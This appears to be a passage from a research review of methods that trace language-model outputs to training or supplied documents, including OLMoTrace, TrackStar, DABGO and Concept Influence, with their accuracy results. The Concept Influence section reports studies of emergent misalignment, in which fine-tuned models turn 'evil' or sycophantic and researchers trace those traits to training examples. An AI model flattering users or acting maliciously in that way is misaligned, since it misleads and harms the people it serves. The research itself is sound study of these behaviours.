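Two recent designs try to build the link to training examples into the network's last layers. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, PRISM, which bases its predictions on "prototypes". A prototype is a list of numbers that training moves close to the network's representations of similar pieces of text. For each prediction, PRISM picks the few closest prototypes and adds up their effects on the score of every possible next word. It also adds a remainder to cover whatever the prototypes miss.

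For example, one prototype might add 4 to the score for "Orwell", another might add 1, and the remainder might add 1.5, for a total of 6.5. These contributions are exact, but the link from a prototype to training examples is looser, because each prototype is traced to the examples that most resemble it. Ley and colleagues treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster and don't require it to match any real example. Training also adjusts the prototypes to improve the model's predictions, so text outside a cluster can help shape that cluster's prototype.

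The PRISM models had between 130 million and 1.6 billion weights and trained on up to 50 billion tokens. Each model's average accuracy across the tests was either higher than that of an ordinary model of the same size or at most 2.5 percentage points lower. Ley and colleagues report that attribution through the prototypes is about 500 times faster than standard methods that use the same amount of memory.

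Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025), in *Provenance Networks*, went further and gave a network one output for every training image. In the simplest version, the network only identifies the training image that matches its input, and that image's label is used as the predicted class. To help the network generalise, the researchers sometimes replaced the target image during training with another from the same class. They also built a version with two branches, one to predict the class and one to identify a training image.

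These are the classification accuracies for the version that only names images, with and without changed answers, and for a two-branch version:

| Dataset | Names images, no changes | Names images, half changed | Two branches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 84.6% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 65.1% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% | 17.0% | 37.1% |
| Dog breeds | 8.4% | 9.3% | 82.6% |

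Forcing every decision through a single training image greatly reduced performance on everything except the digits. The two-branch version avoids most of this loss, but its class prediction doesn't depend on the image the other branch selects. That image is therefore more like a similar case shown next to the answer than a cause of it.

The separation is also incomplete, because all the training images share the earlier layers, and although each image has its own output, each training step adjusts the weights of every output. Kayyam and colleagues tested whether the network could recognise images it had trained on, and it often recognised more than 98% of them. This doesn't show whether removing a particular training image would change the prediction for a new one.

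They also added the two branches to small image generators and found that the generated digits and faces resembled the training images the network identified. But Dai and Gifford showed that resemblance becomes less reliable evidence of influence as the training data grow.

Size is another obstacle. The last layer has one output for each training image, so with 60,000 digits that layer alone has 2,048 × 60,000 weights, or about 123 million. A layer of the same width with one output for each of the 365 million passages in Chang and colleagues' training data would have almost 750 billion. Kayyam and colleagues suggest training on a representative subset instead. With 30% of the digits, the two-branch network still classified 98.9% of test images correctly, but it could no longer identify any of the images left out.

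### Similarity search and learned labels

Guide Labs developed Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, with a tool for tracing its outputs to training data by searching for similar text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, its developers Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) say that they don't estimate the effect of removing an example, and they call their method a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account".

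The index covers about 11 billion chunks of training text. A separate model turned each chunk into 1,024 numbers, which the developers compressed to 64 bytes. When Steerling writes a passage, a small additional network converts its internal numbers into the same format, and the program finds the closest chunks. The index takes up 808 gigabytes. Without compression, the numbers alone would take about 45,000 gigabytes.

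Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 chunks already in the index, and the top ten results included the correct chunk 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression rarely makes the search miss an exact match, but the test doesn't measure whether the chunks found for a new output influenced that output.

Steerling has separate parts, but they represent concepts such as academic publishing rather than sources. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison reflects how building in concepts affects performance, so we can't use it to estimate the effect of separating the training data.

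*DEBUGLM* trains a model to output a label for the dataset behind its answer. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets a label and fine-tuned two 8-billion-weight models on them. Each training example appeared in two forms. One had only the question and answer, and the other added a special marker before the question and the dataset's label after the answer. A developer can later put the marker before a new question to make the model produce a label.

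The two models gave the right label about 96% of the time on questions held back from training. A separate classifier with 1 billion weights, trained only to recognise which dataset a response came from, was correct about 98% of the time. DebugLM also handled finer labels, including one for each of 199 fictional authors, and did better on these than methods that search for similar text. Mo and colleagues say it is an open question whether labels would work for millions of overlapping sources.

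However, a label counts as "right" here if it matches the dataset the question belongs to, even if the model learned the answer somewhere else. One of the datasets, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Before this fine-tuning, one of the two models already answered 77.1% of the WMDP test questions correctly. Afterwards it answered 78.2% correctly and labelled every one as coming from WMDP. It must have learned most of those answers in its original training, which had no labels. The label is a good guide to the kind of question the model received, but it doesn't measure a removal effect.

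Mo and colleagues also trained the models to refuse questions related to a dataset whose label the developer names. The models almost always did so, and they rarely refused other questions. But a refusal only stops the model from answering, whereas taking out a FlexOlmo expert removes what the expert learned.

### Credit for documents supplied with a question

Many AI systems receive documents along with a question, for example from a search engine or a company's files. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) shows that it can be hard to credit the documents that influenced the answer, even when the list of documents is known. The results concern documents supplied when someone uses the system, not the data it was trained on.

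They use a definition of credit that Livni and colleagues proposed in 2024. Suppose a system has an almanac and credits it in 30% of its answers to some question. The definition requires the other 70% of answers to be distributed almost as if the system had never had the almanac. The same must hold for every supplied document, except those the system always credits.

Two numbers, ε and δ, set how close the distributions must be. Let P be the probability of any set of outcomes when the system has the document but doesn't credit it, and let Q be the probability of the same outcomes without the document. Then:

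P ≤ e^ε × Q + δ

The same must be true with P and Q swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions have to be identical.

Language models write one token at a time, so an obvious plan is to give proper credit for each token and then combine the credits. Cohen and Zhang prove that this can fail even if the credit for every token is perfect. Their example is a system with one document that writes two letters, each a or b:

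- The first letter is a with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise b. The document has no effect on this choice, so it gets no credit.
- After a, the system with the document writes a half the time and credits the document, and writes b half the time without crediting it. A system without the document always writes b.
- After b, the next letter is always a. The system with the document always credits it here.

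Each step satisfies the definition with ε and δ equal to zero. After a first letter of a, for instance, the system always writes b when it gives no credit, just as it would without the document. But the complete outputs don't satisfy it:

| Output | With the document | Without the document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aa | 5%, credited | 0% |
| ab | 5%, not credited | 10% |
| ba | 90%, credited | 90% |

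When the system with the document gives no credit, its output is always "ab". Without the document, it would write "ab" only 10% of the time. The missing credit shows that the first letter was "a", even though the document didn't affect that letter. Making the first "a" rarer widens the gap, so for any ε, and any δ below 1, some system gives perfect credit for each token but fails for the whole output.

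Cohen and Zhang also consider adding credit to a finished model that doesn't credit documents. The new system must produce each text with exactly the same probability as the original model, and credit documents about as rarely as the definition allows. They show that, for outputs of ℓ + 1 tokens, this can require a number of queries to the original model that grows at least in proportion to 2^ℓ / (ℓ log ℓ). This minimum almost doubles with each extra token.

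The proof uses a model that generates random zeros and ones. The document affects only the last digit, and only if the earlier digits match a secret sequence. To determine when to credit the document, the program has to find that sequence, which is like guessing the combination of a lock.

This worst-case result assumes that δ is zero and that the program can only sample the model's outputs or ask for their probabilities, without looking inside the model. Cohen and Zhang leave open whether the problem becomes easier if either condition changes. They also point out that the document in their example changes the model's output probabilities by at most 1 in 2^ℓ, which nobody would notice for a long output, yet the definition still requires the system to credit the document in a fixed share of cases. They take this as a sign that the definition may need to change.

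A system can always satisfy the definition by crediting every document it receives. This may be fine for an answer based on three documents, but it would be useless for a large store. The nearest-neighbour model retrieves 1,024 stored positions for each token, so a 500-token answer could credit up to 512,000 entries.

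## What current methods recover from language models

Most language models have no separate store of examples and no experts that belong to particular sources, so researchers must trace outputs by working backwards from the finished model, its training data, or both. On real language models, they have tried searching for matching text, finding supporting documents, and estimating the effect of removing training data. None of these methods divides an output into additive shares that a company could use directly to pay contributors.

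### Text matches

OLMoTrace works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory that publishes its training data. For the largest of these models, which has 32 billion weights, it searches 3.2 billion documents in five steps:

1. Starting from each token of the response, find the longest run of text that also appears in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word. Drop any run that lies inside a longer one.
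2. Keep the most unusual runs. The program multiplies together the frequencies of a run's tokens and prefers runs with a low result. If "of" makes up 2% of all tokens and "the" makes up 4%, "of the" scores 1 in 1,250. Two rare words that each make up one token in 100,000 score 1 in 10 billion. A response of 458 tokens keeps 23 runs.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each run, choosing ten at random if there are more.
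4. Merge runs that overlap, and merge extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with the BM25 keyword formula, using the user's prompt and the model's response as the search query.

The first step is the hardest to do quickly. OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Suppose the response contains "built for the king of Norway", which isn't in the list. The program finds where it would go, between "built for the kids of" and "built for the king of Spain". One of these two neighbors must share the longest opening with the response. Here it is the second, so the longest match is "built for the king of". Each step of the lookup halves the part of the list left to search, and about 40 steps are enough.

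Liu and colleagues used 98 conversations to check whether the documents were on topic. A human expert rated the results of an early version from 0, for a different topic, to 3, for a direct match. The first document for each response averaged 1.90. They then switched to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. GPT-4o gave the final version's first documents an average of 1.82, and 63% of them scored 2 or 3. The rest were about a broader topic or a different one. The team also used GPT-4o's ratings to choose settings, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

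A document can be on the same topic and contain the same words as a model's output without being its source. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase there, but it could also have learned it from many other pages, so Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes.

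Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short pieces that appear in many programs. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a competing method, on a scale where 100% means the true source always ranks first and 50% means it always ranks second.

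Matches may also reveal little about the part of a response that people care about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the OLMoTrace method on a 32-billion-weight OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would account for some of the difference. But even a match for a one-word verdict such as "acceptable" would reveal nothing, because the word appears on so many pages.

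### Supporting documents

Short answers are a problem for text matching in general. If a model answers a question with a name or a date, a useful search has to find the document that states the fact, even if the document and the answer share only a word or two.

To test such searches on facts whose source they knew, Li and colleagues in the DataDignity study had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and ideas that don't exist. They then further trained nine existing models, with up to 8 billion weights, on these articles and several rewritten versions of them. If one of these models later answers a question about an invented person correctly, it almost certainly learned the answer from this collection.

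Some of the rewritten versions paraphrase the article, and others put the same facts into a new setting. A method succeeds if it finds either kind and fails if it finds one of the decoys mentioned earlier, which lack the answers.

Li and colleagues wrote five short questions about each article and asked them in five ways. Sometimes they replaced many of the words with unrelated ones and told the model what each replacement meant. These are the percentages of answers for which each method placed a correct document in its top ten, averaged over the nine models:

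| How they asked the question | Best of 11 text searches | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| With replaced words | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

The trained ranker is a small network that converts answers and documents into lists of numbers. It is trained to place each answer close to its own article and far from unrelated articles, similar articles and decoys. SteerFuse, which needs no such training, compares the answer with the target model's internal numbers when that model reads each document, then combines the result with an ordinary search for similar text. The internal numbers added little on average, and about 96% of the combined method's benefit came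 from the text search. They helped most when the question contained replaced words.

Searching for documents by shared wording failed almost completely. MinHash, one such method, placed a correct document in its top ten for at most 0.1% of answers from the two 8-billion-weight models.

The trained ranker's results are encouraging, but its task was easier than tracing an answer to its source on the web. It searched a few thousand articles and their variants instead of billions of documents. Li and colleagues also trained it on answers whose sources they knew, because they had invented the articles. A developer would need thousands of correct attributions to train a similar ranker for ordinary web pages.

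The test doesn't measure removal effects either. The target models apparently trained on the decoys too, so a decoy that repeats an invented person's name could have influenced an answer about that person, but the scoring would still count ranking it highly as a mistake. Li and colleagues say that a high rank is evidence of support, not a definitive claim about what caused the answer.

### Documents that influence the model

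Chang and colleagues' gradient method, called TrackStar, was a large step forward in 2024, when most earlier work on pretraining data had covered small models or only part of the data. It was the method that ranked a passage about Gerlaw City first for the sentence about Disneyland. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for every training passage and for the output to be traced.
2. Divide each number in a gradient by the typical size of the gradient for that weight, so that a few unusual weights don't dominate.
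3. Use random projection to shorten each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536.
4. Give less importance to directions that many passages share, or that come from the format of the question and not from its content.
5. Scale each shortened gradient to the same length, then multiply a passage's numbers by the output's numbers and add up the results.

The last step matters because long passages tend to have large gradients. Suppose the output's gradient is (1, 0), a long and mostly irrelevant passage has the gradient (30, 40), and a short relevant one has (3, 0). The long passage scores 30 and the short one 3 without scaling, but they score 0.6 and 1 with it. In a search of all 365 million passages without scaling, the top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 1.5% of facts. Scaling raised that share to 39.3%, and adding step 4 raised it to 51.5%.

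Storing the shortened gradients took 87 terabytes, but the developer can reuse them for every output. Chang and colleagues also found that their copy of TRAK scored 40.1% when picking the right sentence from about 300 candidates, but 0.1% when searching 19.6 million. Both scores use the same scale as the code test above.

The paper's clearest evidence that stating a fact differs from influencing the model came from this smaller search. One extra training step on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.52% on average. Sentences chosen by TrackStar raised it by 0.90%, although only about half of its top-ten lists included a sentence that stated the fact. So TrackStar's lower score at finding facts doesn't simply mean it missed the sentences that influence the model most.

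But an extra step at the end of training shows what a sentence would add now rather than what it contributed originally. A model may learn a common fact early in training, after which further statements of it produce small gradients. Chang and colleagues suspect this is why TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts. The passage that first taught the model a fact could therefore rank low in TrackStar and also score low on the test used to evaluate that ranking.

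The passages that TrackStar found often supported an answer indirectly. When the question was about the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a likely answer. When the question was about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia and answered Addis Ababa on that basis, which was correct. Other results look like noise, such as the top passage for a question about the city where Cadillac began, which was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics.

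TrackStar also helped explain some apparent errors. The 8-billion-weight model got 1,592 of the test questions wrong, and for 28.5% of these, TrackStar found a passage that stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were correct alternatives. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian".

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) measured how training a model on an output changes its loss on each training passage. This reverses the usual calculation, which measures how a training passage affects the output. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model, then trains one for ten steps to make the output more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. A passage's score is the difference between its losses in the two copies, so losses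 of 3.1 and 3.4 give a score of 0.3. The highest-scoring passages should be the most influential, assuming that influence works in both directions. Serrà and colleagues did something similar for pictures by making a model unlearn one.

They tested DABGO on two models similar to GPT-2, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and the other on 2 million tokens from old books. To check a method's choices, they gave the model one training step on the chosen passages and measured how much the probability of the output rose or fell. These are the average changes:

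| Method | Wikipedia, 1 passage | Wikipedia, 20 passages | Books, 1 passage | Books, 20 passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 1.6% | 8.9% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 159.1% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 104.4% |
| Similar meaning (Gecko) | 43.5% | 14.5% | 127.5% | 258.5% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 10.3% | 61.7% | 60.6% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 470.7% |

DABGO did best with 20 passages, but keyword search beat it when each method could choose only one Wikipedia passage. TrackStar did little better than chance on Wikipedia, even though its choices had more than twice the effect of keyword search's in Chang and colleagues' test. Berdoz and colleagues left out TrackStar's adjustment for the format of the question. They also used much smaller models, traced whole sentences instead of single facts, and counted falls in probability as well as rises. Any of these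 differences could have changed the result, so a method's success in one test is weak evidence of how it will do in another.

They also ran a small retraining test. For a handful of sentences written in the style of the books, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained the model from scratch. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss on the sentences more than removing the other methods' choices did. Retraining gives much better evidence of a removal effect than an extra training step, but with so few sentences, chance differences between training runs may account for part of the gap. The method would also take a lot of compute for a large model, because every new output requires making two new copies of the model and running each over the training data.

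### Behaviour learned in fine-tuning

Developers often want to know why a model flatters its users or gives harmful advice, but no single output captures such a habit. An influence function applied to one flattering reply may pick out training examples that share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces a trait directly to training examples.

Concept Influence uses a direction, a list of numbers that represents a trait inside the model. Researchers can find one by training a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers. Concept Influence then changes one term in the influence function, replacing the gradient of the loss on a test example with the gradient of how strongly the model's internal numbers point in that direction. It keeps the rest of the formula, including the approximate Hessian from EK-FAC.

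The vector filter takes less compute because it needs no gradients. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a training example produces the internal numbers (2, 1), its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. An example that produces (1, −1) scores −0.2. The score measures how strongly the example expresses the trait, not how much the model would learn from it. Kowal and colleagues point out that an example can score highly even if the model would already have given a similar response, in which case training on it would change little.

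To test these methods, the researchers used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on four datasets that were each half bad and half harmless examples. They then removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the models, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic their answers were.

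Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every case. Concept Influence worked best for the "evil" trait, and the cheaper methods often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. They were also much faster, as the times for scoring 1,000 training examples show:

| Method | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Vector filter, compared with the model's own response | 142 seconds |
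| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

These datasets were unusually favourable to removal because half of the examples were bad and the researchers had added them deliberately. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a tendency that was harder to isolate, that of declining questions nobody can answer. A typical question was how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world.

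They fine-tuned four models with about 1 to 7 billion weights and used influence functions to find the training examples that should most encourage or discourage this habit. One example that should have encouraged it had a user asking for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland* and the model explaining that it couldn't provide one. Luo and colleagues selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and tried three changes:

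- They deleted the selected examples.
- They counted the selected examples twice.
- They kept each question but replaced its response with one that declined to answer, or with one that tried to answer.

Each retraining run started from the same model and used the training data in the same order. Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes changing the habit in the opposite direction from what the influence scores predicted. Other weightings didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the examples' responses had a much larger effect in the intended direction. It also worked better than doing the same to random examples, so the influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

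This result is a problem for tracing, because an influence function is supposed to predict what happens when an example counts for slightly more or less, and here it didn't reliably predict even the direction of the change. That may be because deleting 2.5% of the data isn't a slight change, or because the model learned the same habit from the examples that remained. Either way, the success of rewriting doesn't show that the original responses caused the behaviour, since the model learned something new from the rewritten ones.

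### Whether different methods find the same examples

Retraining a large model to check every score is impractical, but comparing methods might be a useful substitute. If several methods with different approaches identified the same training examples, their agreement could justify more confidence in all of them.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which rely respectively on gradients, the model's internal numbers, the similarity of texts according to a separate model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on five datasets and had every method score 1,000 random documents in each case.

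They first compared complete rankings. Two methods that judged similarity with separate models agreed well, but methods from different families agreed little. The correlation between the gradient methods and the similarity methods was negligible.

The methods agreed more when documents were compared two at a time. This test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would score higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it rose above 65% only between shared words and similarity. The test may overstate agreement, because the prediction rule can learn to reverse a ranking. If one method orders three documents A, B, C and another orders them C, B, A, the first predicts the second perfectly.

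Schoenegger and Roth looked at individual cases to see why the families differ. Keyword methods often picked documents that repeated the same standard instructions. Gradient and similarity methods found documents with a similar kind of response, even when the topics were unrelated. For example, these methods grouped examples of a model refusing a dangerous request with examples of a model stating the date when its knowledge ends.

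Two methods whose rankings barely correlate can't both accurately estimate the same thing, though keyword search was never meant to estimate removal effects. Low agreement doesn't show which method is right, and Schoenegger and Roth didn't try to find out. The comparison also used 1,000 random documents, which would often leave out the few that a method would rank highest in a full search.

*DATE-LM* (2025) compared attribution methods by their usefulness rather than their rankings, on three tasks: choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simple methods that don't attempt attribution were sometimes good enough.

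The methods answer different questions, and their developers measured success in different ways, so the accuracy figures below aren't directly comparable:

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Largest model and data tested | Measured accuracy | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoTrace | Which training documents share exact wording with the output? | All the training data | 32 billion weights, 4.6 trillion tokens | First document on topic for 63% of responses | What caused the output, or the source of reworded text |
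| DataDignity's trained ranker | Which document states the answer? | Candidate documents, the model's internal numbers, and answers with known sources | 8 billion weights, 3,537 articles and their variants | Correct document in the top ten for 52.2% of answers | Whether the document caused the answer |
| TrackStar | Which passages push the model towards the output? | Weights and training data | 8 billion weights, 160 billion tokens | An extra training step raised the answer's probability by 2.11%, compared with 0.83% for keyword search | The effect of leaving a passage out from the start |
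| DABGO | Which passages does training on the output affect most? | Weights and training data | GPT-2-style model, 230 million tokens | Probability changed by 76.7% with 20 passages, compared with 8.9% for random ones | Whether a passage made the output more or less likely |
| Concept Influence | Which fine-tuning examples strengthen a trait? | Weights, fine-tuning data and a direction for the trait | 8 billion weights, four fine-tuning datasets | Best of four methods at reducing the "evil" trait | What the model learned in pretraining |
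| Influence-guided rewriting | Where would a new response change behaviour most? | Weights, fine-tuning data and the ability to retrain | 7 billion weights, one type of fine-tuning data | Larger changes than rewriting random examples | Whether the original responses caused the behaviour |

### What the results justify in practice

Finding copied text is the most reliable use. With an exact search, a newspaper can check in seconds whether a response repeats one of its articles word for word. This doesn't require a removal effect, but the company has to make its training data searchable. Commercial services currently don't disclose what their training data are, according to Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*. An exact search can also miss copied text if a few words were changed, and it may find the same sentence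 on hundreds of pages without showing which of them the model learned it from.

Debugging fine-tuning data is also realistic, because the datasets are much smaller and developers can check the results. A developer could score the examples with the vector filter, remove the worst and retrain the model. Luo and colleagues' results show why the developer should also try removing the same number of random examples. If that works equally well, the scores didn't help. In that case, rewriting the responses may work better than deleting them. A developer with enough compute could use MAGIC to estimate the effect of removing part of the data. None of these methods helps much with behaviors the model had before fine-tuning.

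Choosing data for a new model is a similar problem. The developer needs a set of examples that improves the model as a whole, so errors in individual scores matter less, and a small training run can show whether the selection works. Since *DATE-LM* found no method that was best for every task, it makes sense to try a simple one first. Developers sometimes shorten the list with a method that needs little compute before applying one that needs more. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing both methods from the same family, because a keyword search could discard examples that a gradient method would rank highly.

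Dividing payment among contributors has the weakest support. The scores aren't additive shares, and nobody has checked them against the effect of removing one writer's work from a large model's pretraining data. The choice of method could also decide who gets paid. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick a method that supports their claim, even after other methods had contradicted it.

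Wührl and colleagues argue that no single form of attribution can serve creators, publishers, AI companies and users, because they want different things. They suggest that these groups should negotiate what needs credit in each field before anyone builds a system to provide it. Newsworthy claims need a source, unlike common facts such as "grass is green". If creators mainly want income, a blanket licence could pay them under an agreed formula without tracing individual outputs. But a writer who publishes to build a reputation as an expert would still need users to see whose work it was.
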